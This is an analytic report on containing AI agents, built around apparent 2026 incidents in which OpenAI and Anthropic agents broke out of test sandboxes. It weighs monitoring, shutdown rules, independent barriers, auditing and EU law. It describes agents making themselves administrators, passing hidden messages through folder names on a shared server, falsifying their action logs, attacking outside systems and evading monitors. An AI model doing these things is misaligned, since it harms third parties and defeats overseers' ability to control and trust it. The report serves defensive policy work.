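*Least privilege* means that each user or program gets only the access its job requires. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same ordinary login for the package server, and in June agents combined it with a software flaw to make themselves administrators. When OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6, it removed the shared login from the sandboxes and blocked the route the agents had used, but agents were back on the internet less than two days after the new server started.

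Permissions cover only the operator's own systems, so it would have taken a network limit to keep the agents from reaching the Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally left in public. Permissions also require someone to predict what access a job will need. An agent given too much can misuse it, and one given too little gets stuck. The agents that looked for a way around their limits in July were the ones that had gotten stuck, so blocking an agent at one layer can lead it to test the next. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they give it to a model.

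Quotas on computing power and spending follow the same principle. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have tools to detect their own agents misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

Shared services need separate treatment because an agent may be able to misuse one without exceeding its permissions. Wijk and colleagues explain that the package server wasn't designed to keep its users apart, so agents could notice each other's downloads before any of them tried to communicate. On the main message board in July, agents wrote their messages as folder names. This required only the minimal rights needed to install software, so tightening administrator access would not have closed the board. OpenAI eventually removed the package server from its research sandboxes, and Anthropic has retired some shared internal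 services.

Operators share services because one store of software can supply thousands of sandboxes. If each sandbox has its own copy, or has its software installed in advance, the operator pays for more storage and maintenance, and researchers lose time whenever an agent needs something they didn't predict.

### Guarding the model itself

A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's sandbox, monitoring or off switch, so stealing the weights bypasses every other layer of containment. A person could steal them, or the model itself could, acting as an agent. In Anthropic's incidents, no model copied out its own weights.

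The simplest protection is to run the agent's commands on a machine that doesn't hold the weights. Anthropic does this by allowing its testers a single connection, which passes text between the sandbox and the model while the model stays where it is. Limits on outgoing data also help, because a large model's weights are enormous files. OpenAI has alarms for unusual volumes of outgoing traffic. After the incident, it moved the weights of the research model and its close relatives into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Anthropic had already reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that contain weights.

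Restricting which accounts can access the weights protects them only if nobody hijacks one of the remaining accounts. On July 19, agents obtained access tokens for the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys for its cloud systems. A thief could use that kind of access to work towards the weights. Restrictions also delay legitimate research, since staff need the weights to retrain a model or study its inner workings.

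### Monitoring, shutdown and the people on call

The layers so far are meant to make an action impossible. Monitoring is meant to catch problems in time, on the assumption that some of those layers will fail. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged system. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators, which need more computing power and examine the agent's reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use with tools.

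Looking at the whole sequence of actions matters for agents that work for hours or days, because each step can look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a long-horizon model, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of entire sequences before restoring access to some users.

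Anthropic built a monitor that checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to modify the design for training environments, because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it could learn to avoid the monitor instead of the behaviour.

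A monitor needs an accurate record of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts by making it appear that they had run a different command from the one they ran. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but both support the old requirement that the record be written somewhere the agent can't access.

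OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between types of work. At 20%, a developer with 1,200 processors would use about 1,000 to run its agents and 200 to monitor them.

Shutdown, as a containment layer, requires the operator to know everything that is running. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on July 29 it found another version still in use, with little traffic. It is now developing tools that can stop evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

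Operators can also end a shutdown too early. Gruetzemacher, writing about far larger emergencies, distinguishes halting a dangerous system from removing the threat, and warns that lifting the restrictions before the threat is removed would bring back the original danger, partly because the system might have left dormant copies on other devices. OpenAI's restart on July 7 went wrong for a more ordinary reason. The same kind of agents went back to the same impossible tasks with the same shared server.

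For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that operators set up beforehand and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Because the reset is quick, a false alarm causes little disruption. But the person on call may hesitate to interrupt a run of several days if it would have to start again from the beginning.

The last layer is therefore a rule about what that person does. OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes after its system detects something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this new rule, the responders who let the run continue on June 27 would have been expected to pause it, because the alert was genuine.

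If OpenAI meets both targets, an hour could still pass between detection and pause. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but too late for the malicious package Claude published, which was online for only about an hour. Only a monitor that blocks actions beforehand is fast enough for those that take effect at once and reach strangers, such as publishing software.

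The rule also depends on tired people making good decisions about unfamiliar alerts. Anthropic found that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

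### What the changes cost

Adding these layers interrupted a great deal of work at both companies. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company also reported in August that a significant number of Astra workloads would remain paused until staff moved them to more secure environments.

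One figure gives an idea of the scale. On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra to high-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. In the following week, the share of graphics processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Much of the hardware evidently found other work, so the price was mainly delay to the most capable model. (The two percentages start from different totals and can't simply be subtracted.)

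Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. It did most of this between April and early summer, before it knew of any incident. After July it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review at the end of August.

This burden looks large partly because the companies took it on all at once. Building a sandbox with its own software store from the start is easier than stopping a research programme to replace one that thousands of experiments already depend on. The companies also reported the burden themselves, when both had reason to show that they were taking the matter seriously.

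Some of the new measures take almost no effort. Anthropic now asks testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because the instruction still applies if the agent turns out to have access. OpenAI found in a later test that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standard instructions and software that its customers get. That is a best case from preliminary experiments, and an agent can disregard instructions.

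### Why the layers must be independent

Anthropic admits that its evaluations had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more than one. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then got out through the package server. Several barriers protect much better than one, but only if they are independent, meaning that they don't share a cause of failure.

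Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and each fails once in 100 tries. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or one in a million. Now suppose instead that 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a stolen administrator password. With *p* for the failure rate of each barrier and β for the shared portion, the chance that all of them fail is

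P(all fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

The shared cause contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Independent failures of all three barriers add less than one in a million. The barriers therefore fail together in about one of every 2,000 runs, roughly 500 times the rate from the first calculation. Over 20,000 runs, that means about ten escapes instead of a 2% chance of one.

The numbers are invented, but the formula is also useful for comparing improvements. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness leaves the result at one in 2,000. Making each of the three original barriers ten times as reliable improves it to one in 20,000. Reducing only the shared portion, from 5% to 1%, improves it to about one in 10,000, but finding one shared password may be much easier than rebuilding three barriers.

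At OpenAI, one badly isolated package server undermined the network limits, the separation between agents and the clean-up after each run, because agents could use it to reach the internet, exchange messages and leave stolen keys. In Anthropic's case, the shared cause of the failures was the mistaken belief that the environment was offline. Claude's instructions repeated the mistake, so they couldn't compensate for the open connection.

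The calculation understates the risk because it treats each attempt as independent. A software flaw remains until someone repairs it, so an agent that finds one can use it repeatedly. OpenAI's agents also told each other what they had found. After the first success, the barrier's failure rate is close to 100% for every agent told about the flaw.

A more capable model is also a shared cause of failure. If it raises the failure rate of each barrier from one in 100 to one in ten, even three fully independent barriers fail together once in 1,000 tries, a thousand times as often as before. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues proposed combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that the skill that defeats one is of little use against the next, and adding alarms that give staff time to act between one breach and the next. OpenAI now states a similar principle, that each security objective needs several overlapping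 and independent controls. But it also expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models. If the defending model and the contained model had similar training, they may well have the same blind spots.

### What the impossibility proof proves

Some computer scientists argue that it is impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offers a proof based on the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly for every possible program and input.

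No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes, so the checker's answer for the new program would also show whether T finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

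The proof is sound, but it concerns a very demanding kind of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and lets it run otherwise*. Real containment doesn't have to meet the second condition. A sandbox can block all outgoing traffic, including many harmless messages, without determining which ones are harmful. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that blocks an action whenever it can't determine whether the action is safe.

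The checker must also handle every possible program, with no limit on time or memory, but a developer has one model, on finite hardware, with a deadline for each run. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts a similar impossibility result for judging arbitrary AI models and concludes that developers should build the guarantee into the system from the start. It calls for designs that are certain to halt after a finite number of steps. A built-in step limit achieves this, but the guarantee is modest because an agent can do a lot of damage before it reaches the limit.

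The proof even relies on a form of working containment. To show that the new program is harmful only if T finishes, Alfonseca and colleagues have to assume that T can't harm anybody while it is running, and they justify this by treating T as isolated from the outside world. They show that it is impossible to predict perfectly what a program would do if it were let out, which doesn't show that the program can't be kept in.

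Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that people run billions of programs every day without any such guarantee and are safe enough for practical purposes, and that engineers can formally verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They object that a superintelligence limited in this way couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, the problems people would want it to solve. This argument about usefulness is more persuasive than the theorem. Undecidability had nothing to do with how agents got out in 2026. For example, engineers could have found the open connection at Anthropic's partner by trying to load a web page.

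### Can containment replace alignment?

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues described containment as a way to test and develop AI systems that would eventually be safe without it. They agreed with critics that it was no long-term solution, and they never thought it could replace *alignment*, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Containment is difficult because a system has to affect the world to be useful, and each way of affecting it is also a way out. Babcock and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked the people guarding it into letting him out, although they had a financial incentive to refuse. A firewall would not have changed the outcome, though a role-play between humans can't establish what an AI could do.

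Gruetzemacher is more hopeful, arguing that defenders don't have to outwit a superior system if their barriers rest on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Examples include cryptographic authorisation built into the hardware of autonomous machines, and physical switches that let people cut the power. These measures limit what a hostile system can do, but they would offer less protection against an everyday agent that has a company's permission to read email, spend money and change files, because the harm could come from access the company granted deliberately.

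There is also direct evidence that training affects how hard agents try to get past their barriers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat for reward. In simulations based partly on the 2026 incidents, the model was prone to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training misbehaved far less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models. A developer that removes opportunities to cheat from its training environments therefore reduces the number of escape attempts its sandbox has to withstand, which improving the sandbox cannot do.

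A developer cannot rely on alignment until it can tell whether the model is aligned, and Anthropic concedes that reliably identifying a model's most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult. To find out, the developer has to run the model, with tools, on tasks hard enough to reveal what it would do. Babcock and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that testing whether a system is safe to test may itself be unsafe.

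## How a containment standard can be graded and tested

A developer has to run a model to find out whether it is safe, so somebody has to decide beforehand how strong the sandbox must be. To become a standard, a list of measures such as network limits, separate logins and monitors also needs a *trigger* (the situation in which the standard applies), a required level of protection, a test of whether the developer has reached that level, and someone to check the result.

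A sensible trigger depends on both what the model can do and which safeguards are off. GPT-5.6 Sol without filters needs a great deal of containment, but a model that can't write a working attack needs little even without them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rule. The rule has a fairly clear trigger, based on the model's abilities and its use of tools, and a required level, set as time limits for raising an alert and pausing the work. But it has no outside checker, so OpenAI itself decides which models are capable enough to count, whether the monitor works and when to change the rule.

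### Prescribing equipment or prescribing results

A containment standard can require specific equipment, as in "Run every agent in a virtual machine", or a result, as in "An agent in the sandbox must be unable to send data to any computer outside the test". An inspector can check the equipment rule in minutes, and the developer knows exactly how to comply. But a developer can comply and still leave the agent a way out, as OpenAI did with the package server.

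A rule about results goes straight to what matters, but compliance is hard to prove. Suppose a developer lets agents try to escape 300 times and none succeeds. If *p* is the true chance of escape per attempt, the chance of seeing no escapes is

P(no escapes in 300 attempts) = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If *n* escape attempts all fail, the test rules out, with the usual 95% confidence, only escape rates above roughly 3/*n*. For example, about 300 failed attempts rule out only rates above 1%. A developer that plans 20,000 runs and wants to show that it should expect no more than one escape would need about 60,000 attempts without an escape. The attempts also have to resemble the real runs, and a model with another month of training may try something that none of the earlier agents tried.

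A workable standard probably needs rules about both equipment and results. Inspectors can check the equipment every time, and occasional tests of the result show whether the equipment works.

### How laboratories and reactors do it

American laboratories use four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe in a joint manual. Level 1 is for microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill, and a bench and a sink are most of what it requires. Level 4 is for microbes such as Marburg virus that often kill and have no approved vaccine or treatment. Staff there work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends on the planned work as well as the microbe, because growing large volumes or making a fine spray raises the danger. (Switching off a model's filters changes the danger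 in much the same way.)

The biosafety manual specifies both equipment and results. A level 3 laboratory, for example, needs self-closing doors, but its air must also flow inwards, and staff have to verify this before the laboratory opens and at least once a year afterwards. The manual is advisory, but laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes must follow binding rules, and federal inspectors check them.

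In a typical nuclear power plant, radioactive material has to get through several barriers to escape: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and finally the containment building. American rules also require the main safety systems to work even if any single component fails. To test the building, the operator pumps it full of air and measures how much leaks out. The limit is often around 0.1 per cent of the air per day. Operators can follow either a prescribed test schedule or one based on performance, which allows a building with a good record up to 15 years between full tests.

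After the Hugging Face attack, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that developers should treat test environments like biocontainment laboratories (TAG24, *OpenAI model goes rogue during test*). He still wanted them to test with lowered guardrails, to learn in advance what future models will be able to do. A policy paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposes a national scale of AI hazard levels modelled on biosafety levels and on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. Federal agencies would have six months to publish them, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the companies to check the safeguards.

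The comparison is limited because an AI agent can search for gaps in its containment, and a virus or steam can't. A filter that stops particles of a certain size this year will still stop them next year if staff maintain it. An agent that fails at one barrier tries another, and it may tell many other agents what worked, so a good leak test from last year is weak evidence about this year's model. Biologists also usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a laboratory, whereas AI developers often have to evaluate a model before they know how much containment the evaluation needed.

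Nuclear regulators' experience with opponents who look for gaps comes from protecting plants against people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines the kind of attacker that a plant must be able to defeat. About every three years, a mock assault team tries to reach the plant's vital equipment while inspectors watch. This is a better model for AI containment than the leak test. The standard would describe an attacker and require the developer to let one try to break the containment.

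Even a well-designed test won't help if people ignore bad results. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in June 2026. Its staff had seen the agents' message board twice, and a checklist of installed barriers would have had no place to record what they saw.

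### What existing AI standards cover

Existing work on preventing the theft of models is much more developed than work on containing them. The clearest example is the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger attacker, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. RAND's scale has the form a containment standard needs, because it defines the attacker first and then the defences needed. Some of those defences, such as limits on outgoing data, also hinder an escaping agent. But OpenAI could have met level 5 for its weights and still have let its agents attack Hugging Face, because the agents only had to send commands out and could leave the weights in place.

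In their safety frameworks, developers name the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards they will add when a model has them. The idea came from METR in 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. The frameworks are strongest on these triggers and cover the control of models inside the company in much less detail. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, looked for public plans to control internal models in late 2025 and found none at Anthropic or OpenAI (*Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions*, 2025).

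The same review did find some relevant promises. Anthropic promised that once its models could fully automate the work of junior AI researchers, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model with a "High" cybersecurity rating. It isn't clear that this requirement would have covered ExploitGym, which was an evaluation rather than ordinary internal use.

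OpenAI went further on September 29, 2026, with guidelines for reinforcement learning that address containment directly. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend using snapshots of the model taken during training to attack the sandbox, then closing the gaps this reveals. They recommend testing every service the model could touch in the same way, including stores of cached web pages. They also call for keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can overwrite and setting up alerts that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines don't cover a model's use after training, inside or outside the company.

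OpenAI says it is building towards *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It warns that it will be hard to make these as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new behaviour. Much of aviation's rigour comes from documentation. Kierans and colleagues describe DO-178C, an aviation software standard that requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life so that auditors can follow what the developer did. For a sandbox, the equivalent would be a record that links every barrier to the threat it should stop and to the test that showed it could.

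The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It helps organisations assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and manage them, but it doesn't specify how isolated a dangerous model should be. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, written for ordinary computer systems, is more useful here. It includes controls for blocking network traffic by default and for detecting outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems. These are close to what OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations needed.

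NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. According to Semafor's *View*, an opinion piece, the federal government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, under a framework it does not plan to publish. A review tied to release comes too late to check how a model is contained during research. OpenAI never intended to release the model that accounted for most of the attack on Hugging Face, so no release date would have triggered a review.

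International bodies have concentrated on how companies manage AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, a company can have its AI management certified, much as factories do for quality control. An auditor can check whether someone is responsible for containment and reviews it regularly, but the standard has no grade for how hard a sandbox is to escape. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that international risk standards are systematic and well tested in other high-risk industries, but often abstract, not designed for the most advanced AI, and slow to change. It recommends combining them with AI companies' own safety frameworks, which are more specific about AI but less systematic.

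### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* lists the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Companies would monitor their models during training and use, and ensure that the models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator would assess them, and a committee of independent directors would oversee everyone involved.

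The clause about hacking is a containment requirement that prescribes a result, but it has no trigger, level or test. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight and uses the word "should", although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and has considerable influence over what that auditor examines.

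The companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with administration officials to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then. The technical controls may take longer. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that by December 31 the companies will announce only a roadmap and timeline for the controls that keep models out of other systems.

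On this schedule, the auditors come a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have little to check a sandbox against except the company's own rules.

Auditors could still be very useful if they get to see enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. That is the right scope for containment, because an auditor who tested only Claude would have learned nothing about the open connection at Anthropic's testing partner. Eastland reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The criticism has some force for tests of whether a model is aligned, since experts disagree about what the results mean, but less for tests of a sandbox, since an auditor can send a message from the inside and see whether it arrives.

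A government body could do the checking instead of a private firm. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal to create a new industry of private assessors, points out that there are only about five leading developers. With so few to assess, it suggests, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. But it also warns that a requirement to pass a CAISI review would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools, which would have to keep up with every major release.

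### A sample requirement, tested on the Hugging Face attack

The following draft shows what a complete standard might look like for one kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The requirement applies whenever a model takes a test of its hacking ability, can run code, and has any of its usual cyber safeguards switched off.
2. Before the test, someone who did not build the sandbox lists every path by which data could leave it, including paths through shared services, and tries each one from the inside.
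3. The sandbox must still hold if an agent takes complete control of its own machine and of any one service it can contact.
4. Many copies of the developer's strongest available model spend 72 hours trying to get out. A single escape means that the sandbox fails.
5. The system writes its record of the agents' actions to storage that they can't alter.
6. A named person on duty, who does not report to the team running the test, may stop it without asking anyone. If nobody answers a serious alert within 15 minutes, the run stops automatically.
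7. After a stop, the developer may not restart until it has found the cause and the sandbox has passed items 2 to 4 again.
8. An outside assessor reviews the results before the test begins and receives every serious alert afterwards.

Item 3 adapts the rule that a reactor's safety systems must still work after any single failure, and item 4 adapts the mock assault. Developers can already do some of this. Before OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training, it had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environment, and the agents found a series of weaknesses. By November, OpenAI also had a central "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

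An inspection under the draft would have caught OpenAI's main mistake before the ExploitGym runs started. Anyone listing the paths out of the sandbox would have found the package server, which could reach the internet. Under item 3, the inspector would then have had to assume that an agent controlled that server, so the sandbox would have failed the inspection even if nobody knew about the software flaw that the agents later used. To pass, OpenAI would have had to supply the software packages in some other way.

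If OpenAI had gone ahead anyway, item 7 would have given it another chance before the July 7 restart. A 72-hour trial with similar agents would probably have exposed the remaining flaw in the rebuilt server.

The draft does worse on the events of June 27. Item 6 gives someone the authority to stop a run and covers the case where nobody answers an alert. But OpenAI's staff did answer, and advised that stopping was unnecessary. Independence from the research team may or may not have made them more cautious. Item 6 should also require the person on duty to stop the run if an agent gains administrator rights outside its sandbox or reaches an unapproved computer.

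The trigger is also too narrow. The agent that first probed the package server on May 8 was working on a spreadsheet, so the draft would not have applied to it. The draft also would not have applied to a later incident on September 20, when a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address book, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged that breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

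A better trigger would depend on the model's abilities and tools, regardless of the task. It would cover much of a developer's research, so requiring a 72-hour trial before each experiment would be impractical. The developer could instead have each type of sandbox approved once, with a new trial whenever the sandbox changes or a more capable model is about to use it.

### Do fixed standards age too fast?

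The September incident also supports the most common objection to written containment standards, which is that standards bodies work too slowly to keep up with AI. OpenAI had spent August strengthening its research environments, and a model still got out the following month. The American biosafety manual, by comparison, has gone through six editions since 1984. The Semafor piece compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress, and argues that there isn't yet a real method for certifying a model as safe.

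How quickly a standard becomes outdated depends on what it specifies. A rule that names a product or lists known flaws could be out of date within weeks. Item 4 gets harder to pass as models improve, because the attacker is always the strongest model available. Item 5 hardly ages, since Babcock and colleagues were asking for the same thing in 2016. The developer had neglected long-established precautions before the July attack, although the attack did involve new abilities.

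A model used to attack a sandbox might not try its hardest if it recognises the test, which would make the sandbox look stronger than it is. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models realise they are being tested and setting limits beyond which work should not proceed. Another problem is that when a model more capable than all its predecessors is first run, no equally capable attacker exists. A snapshot from the model's own training comes closest, but running it is also risky, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first.

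Practical burden may be a bigger obstacle than age. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested after the July attack that developers could cut the internet connection entirely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. OpenAI has since chosen a milder approach, training models on simulated sites and stored copies of web pages.

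Adler's second point is a good argument for a common standard. A company that slows its research to build better sandboxes loses less ground if its competitors have to build them too. A voluntary standard slows only the companies that choose to follow it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now cites its own incidents to argue for stronger safety and security standards across the industry, and it wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

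## What statutes and regulators already require

No law prescribes most of the containment measures described so far, so developers can drop them at any time. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 do require developers of the most capable models to manage the risk of losing control of those models, but neither specifies how strong a sandbox must be. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on January 1, 2027. Computer-crime statutes punish people who break into other people's systems, but usually only if they did so intentionally.

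Public authorities enforce these laws and can often act before anyone is hurt. Any fine goes to the government, so a company like Hugging Face would still have to sue for its own losses. (It may be able to use a breach of the statute as evidence of negligence.)

### What the AI Act demands

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI models on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. Article 55 gives the providers of such models four duties:

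- to test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- to protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

When an agent breaks out, the duty to reduce systemic risks matters more than the cybersecurity duty, which sounds closer to containment but is mainly about preventing theft of the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address.

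The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the detail. Signing is voluntary, and following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act but is not conclusive proof. An appendix to the code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists power-seeking among the possible sources. A signatory must work out scenarios for this risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and continue developing or using the model only if the risk stays within that limit.

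The code also requires a signatory to reassess its safety framework when it has reasonable grounds, such as a near miss, to think the framework is no longer adequate. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents in a test had taken administrator control of an internal server. This looks like a near miss, though the Act may not have applied to the test.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the code's security measures, which include preventing unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders. These measures overlap with containment, but a developer could protect its weights perfectly and still let an agent send commands to somebody else's server.

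The code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A signatory has two days if the model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds that the code leaves open the criteria for which events must be reported.

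Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the summer's incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on July 20 and announced it the next day, so it would have met a five-day deadline that started that day. Anthropic had found its three incidents by July 24 and published them on July 30. If the five-day deadline applied, it would have run out on July 29, so whether Anthropic met it depends on when it told the Commission.

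The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

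### Does the Act cover tests of an unreleased model?

The companies' best defence is that the EU AI Act does not apply to research. *Article 2* excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. *Recital 25*, in the Act's explanatory introduction, confirms that this exclusion covers even research aimed at a product. A separate exclusion covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. The EU amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change these exclusions.

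The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, therefore treats models still in development as outside the Act entirely. On this reading, the Commission has no authority under the Act over most of the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

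According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a European Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

An AI agent's escape does not by itself end the exclusion. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in a commercial activity. A provider whose agent breaks into a company's servers has not supplied it to anyone.

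The Commission has better arguments. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so OpenAI already had duties for that model and was hardly testing it "prior to" its release. OpenAI could reply that the version without filters was a separate research model.

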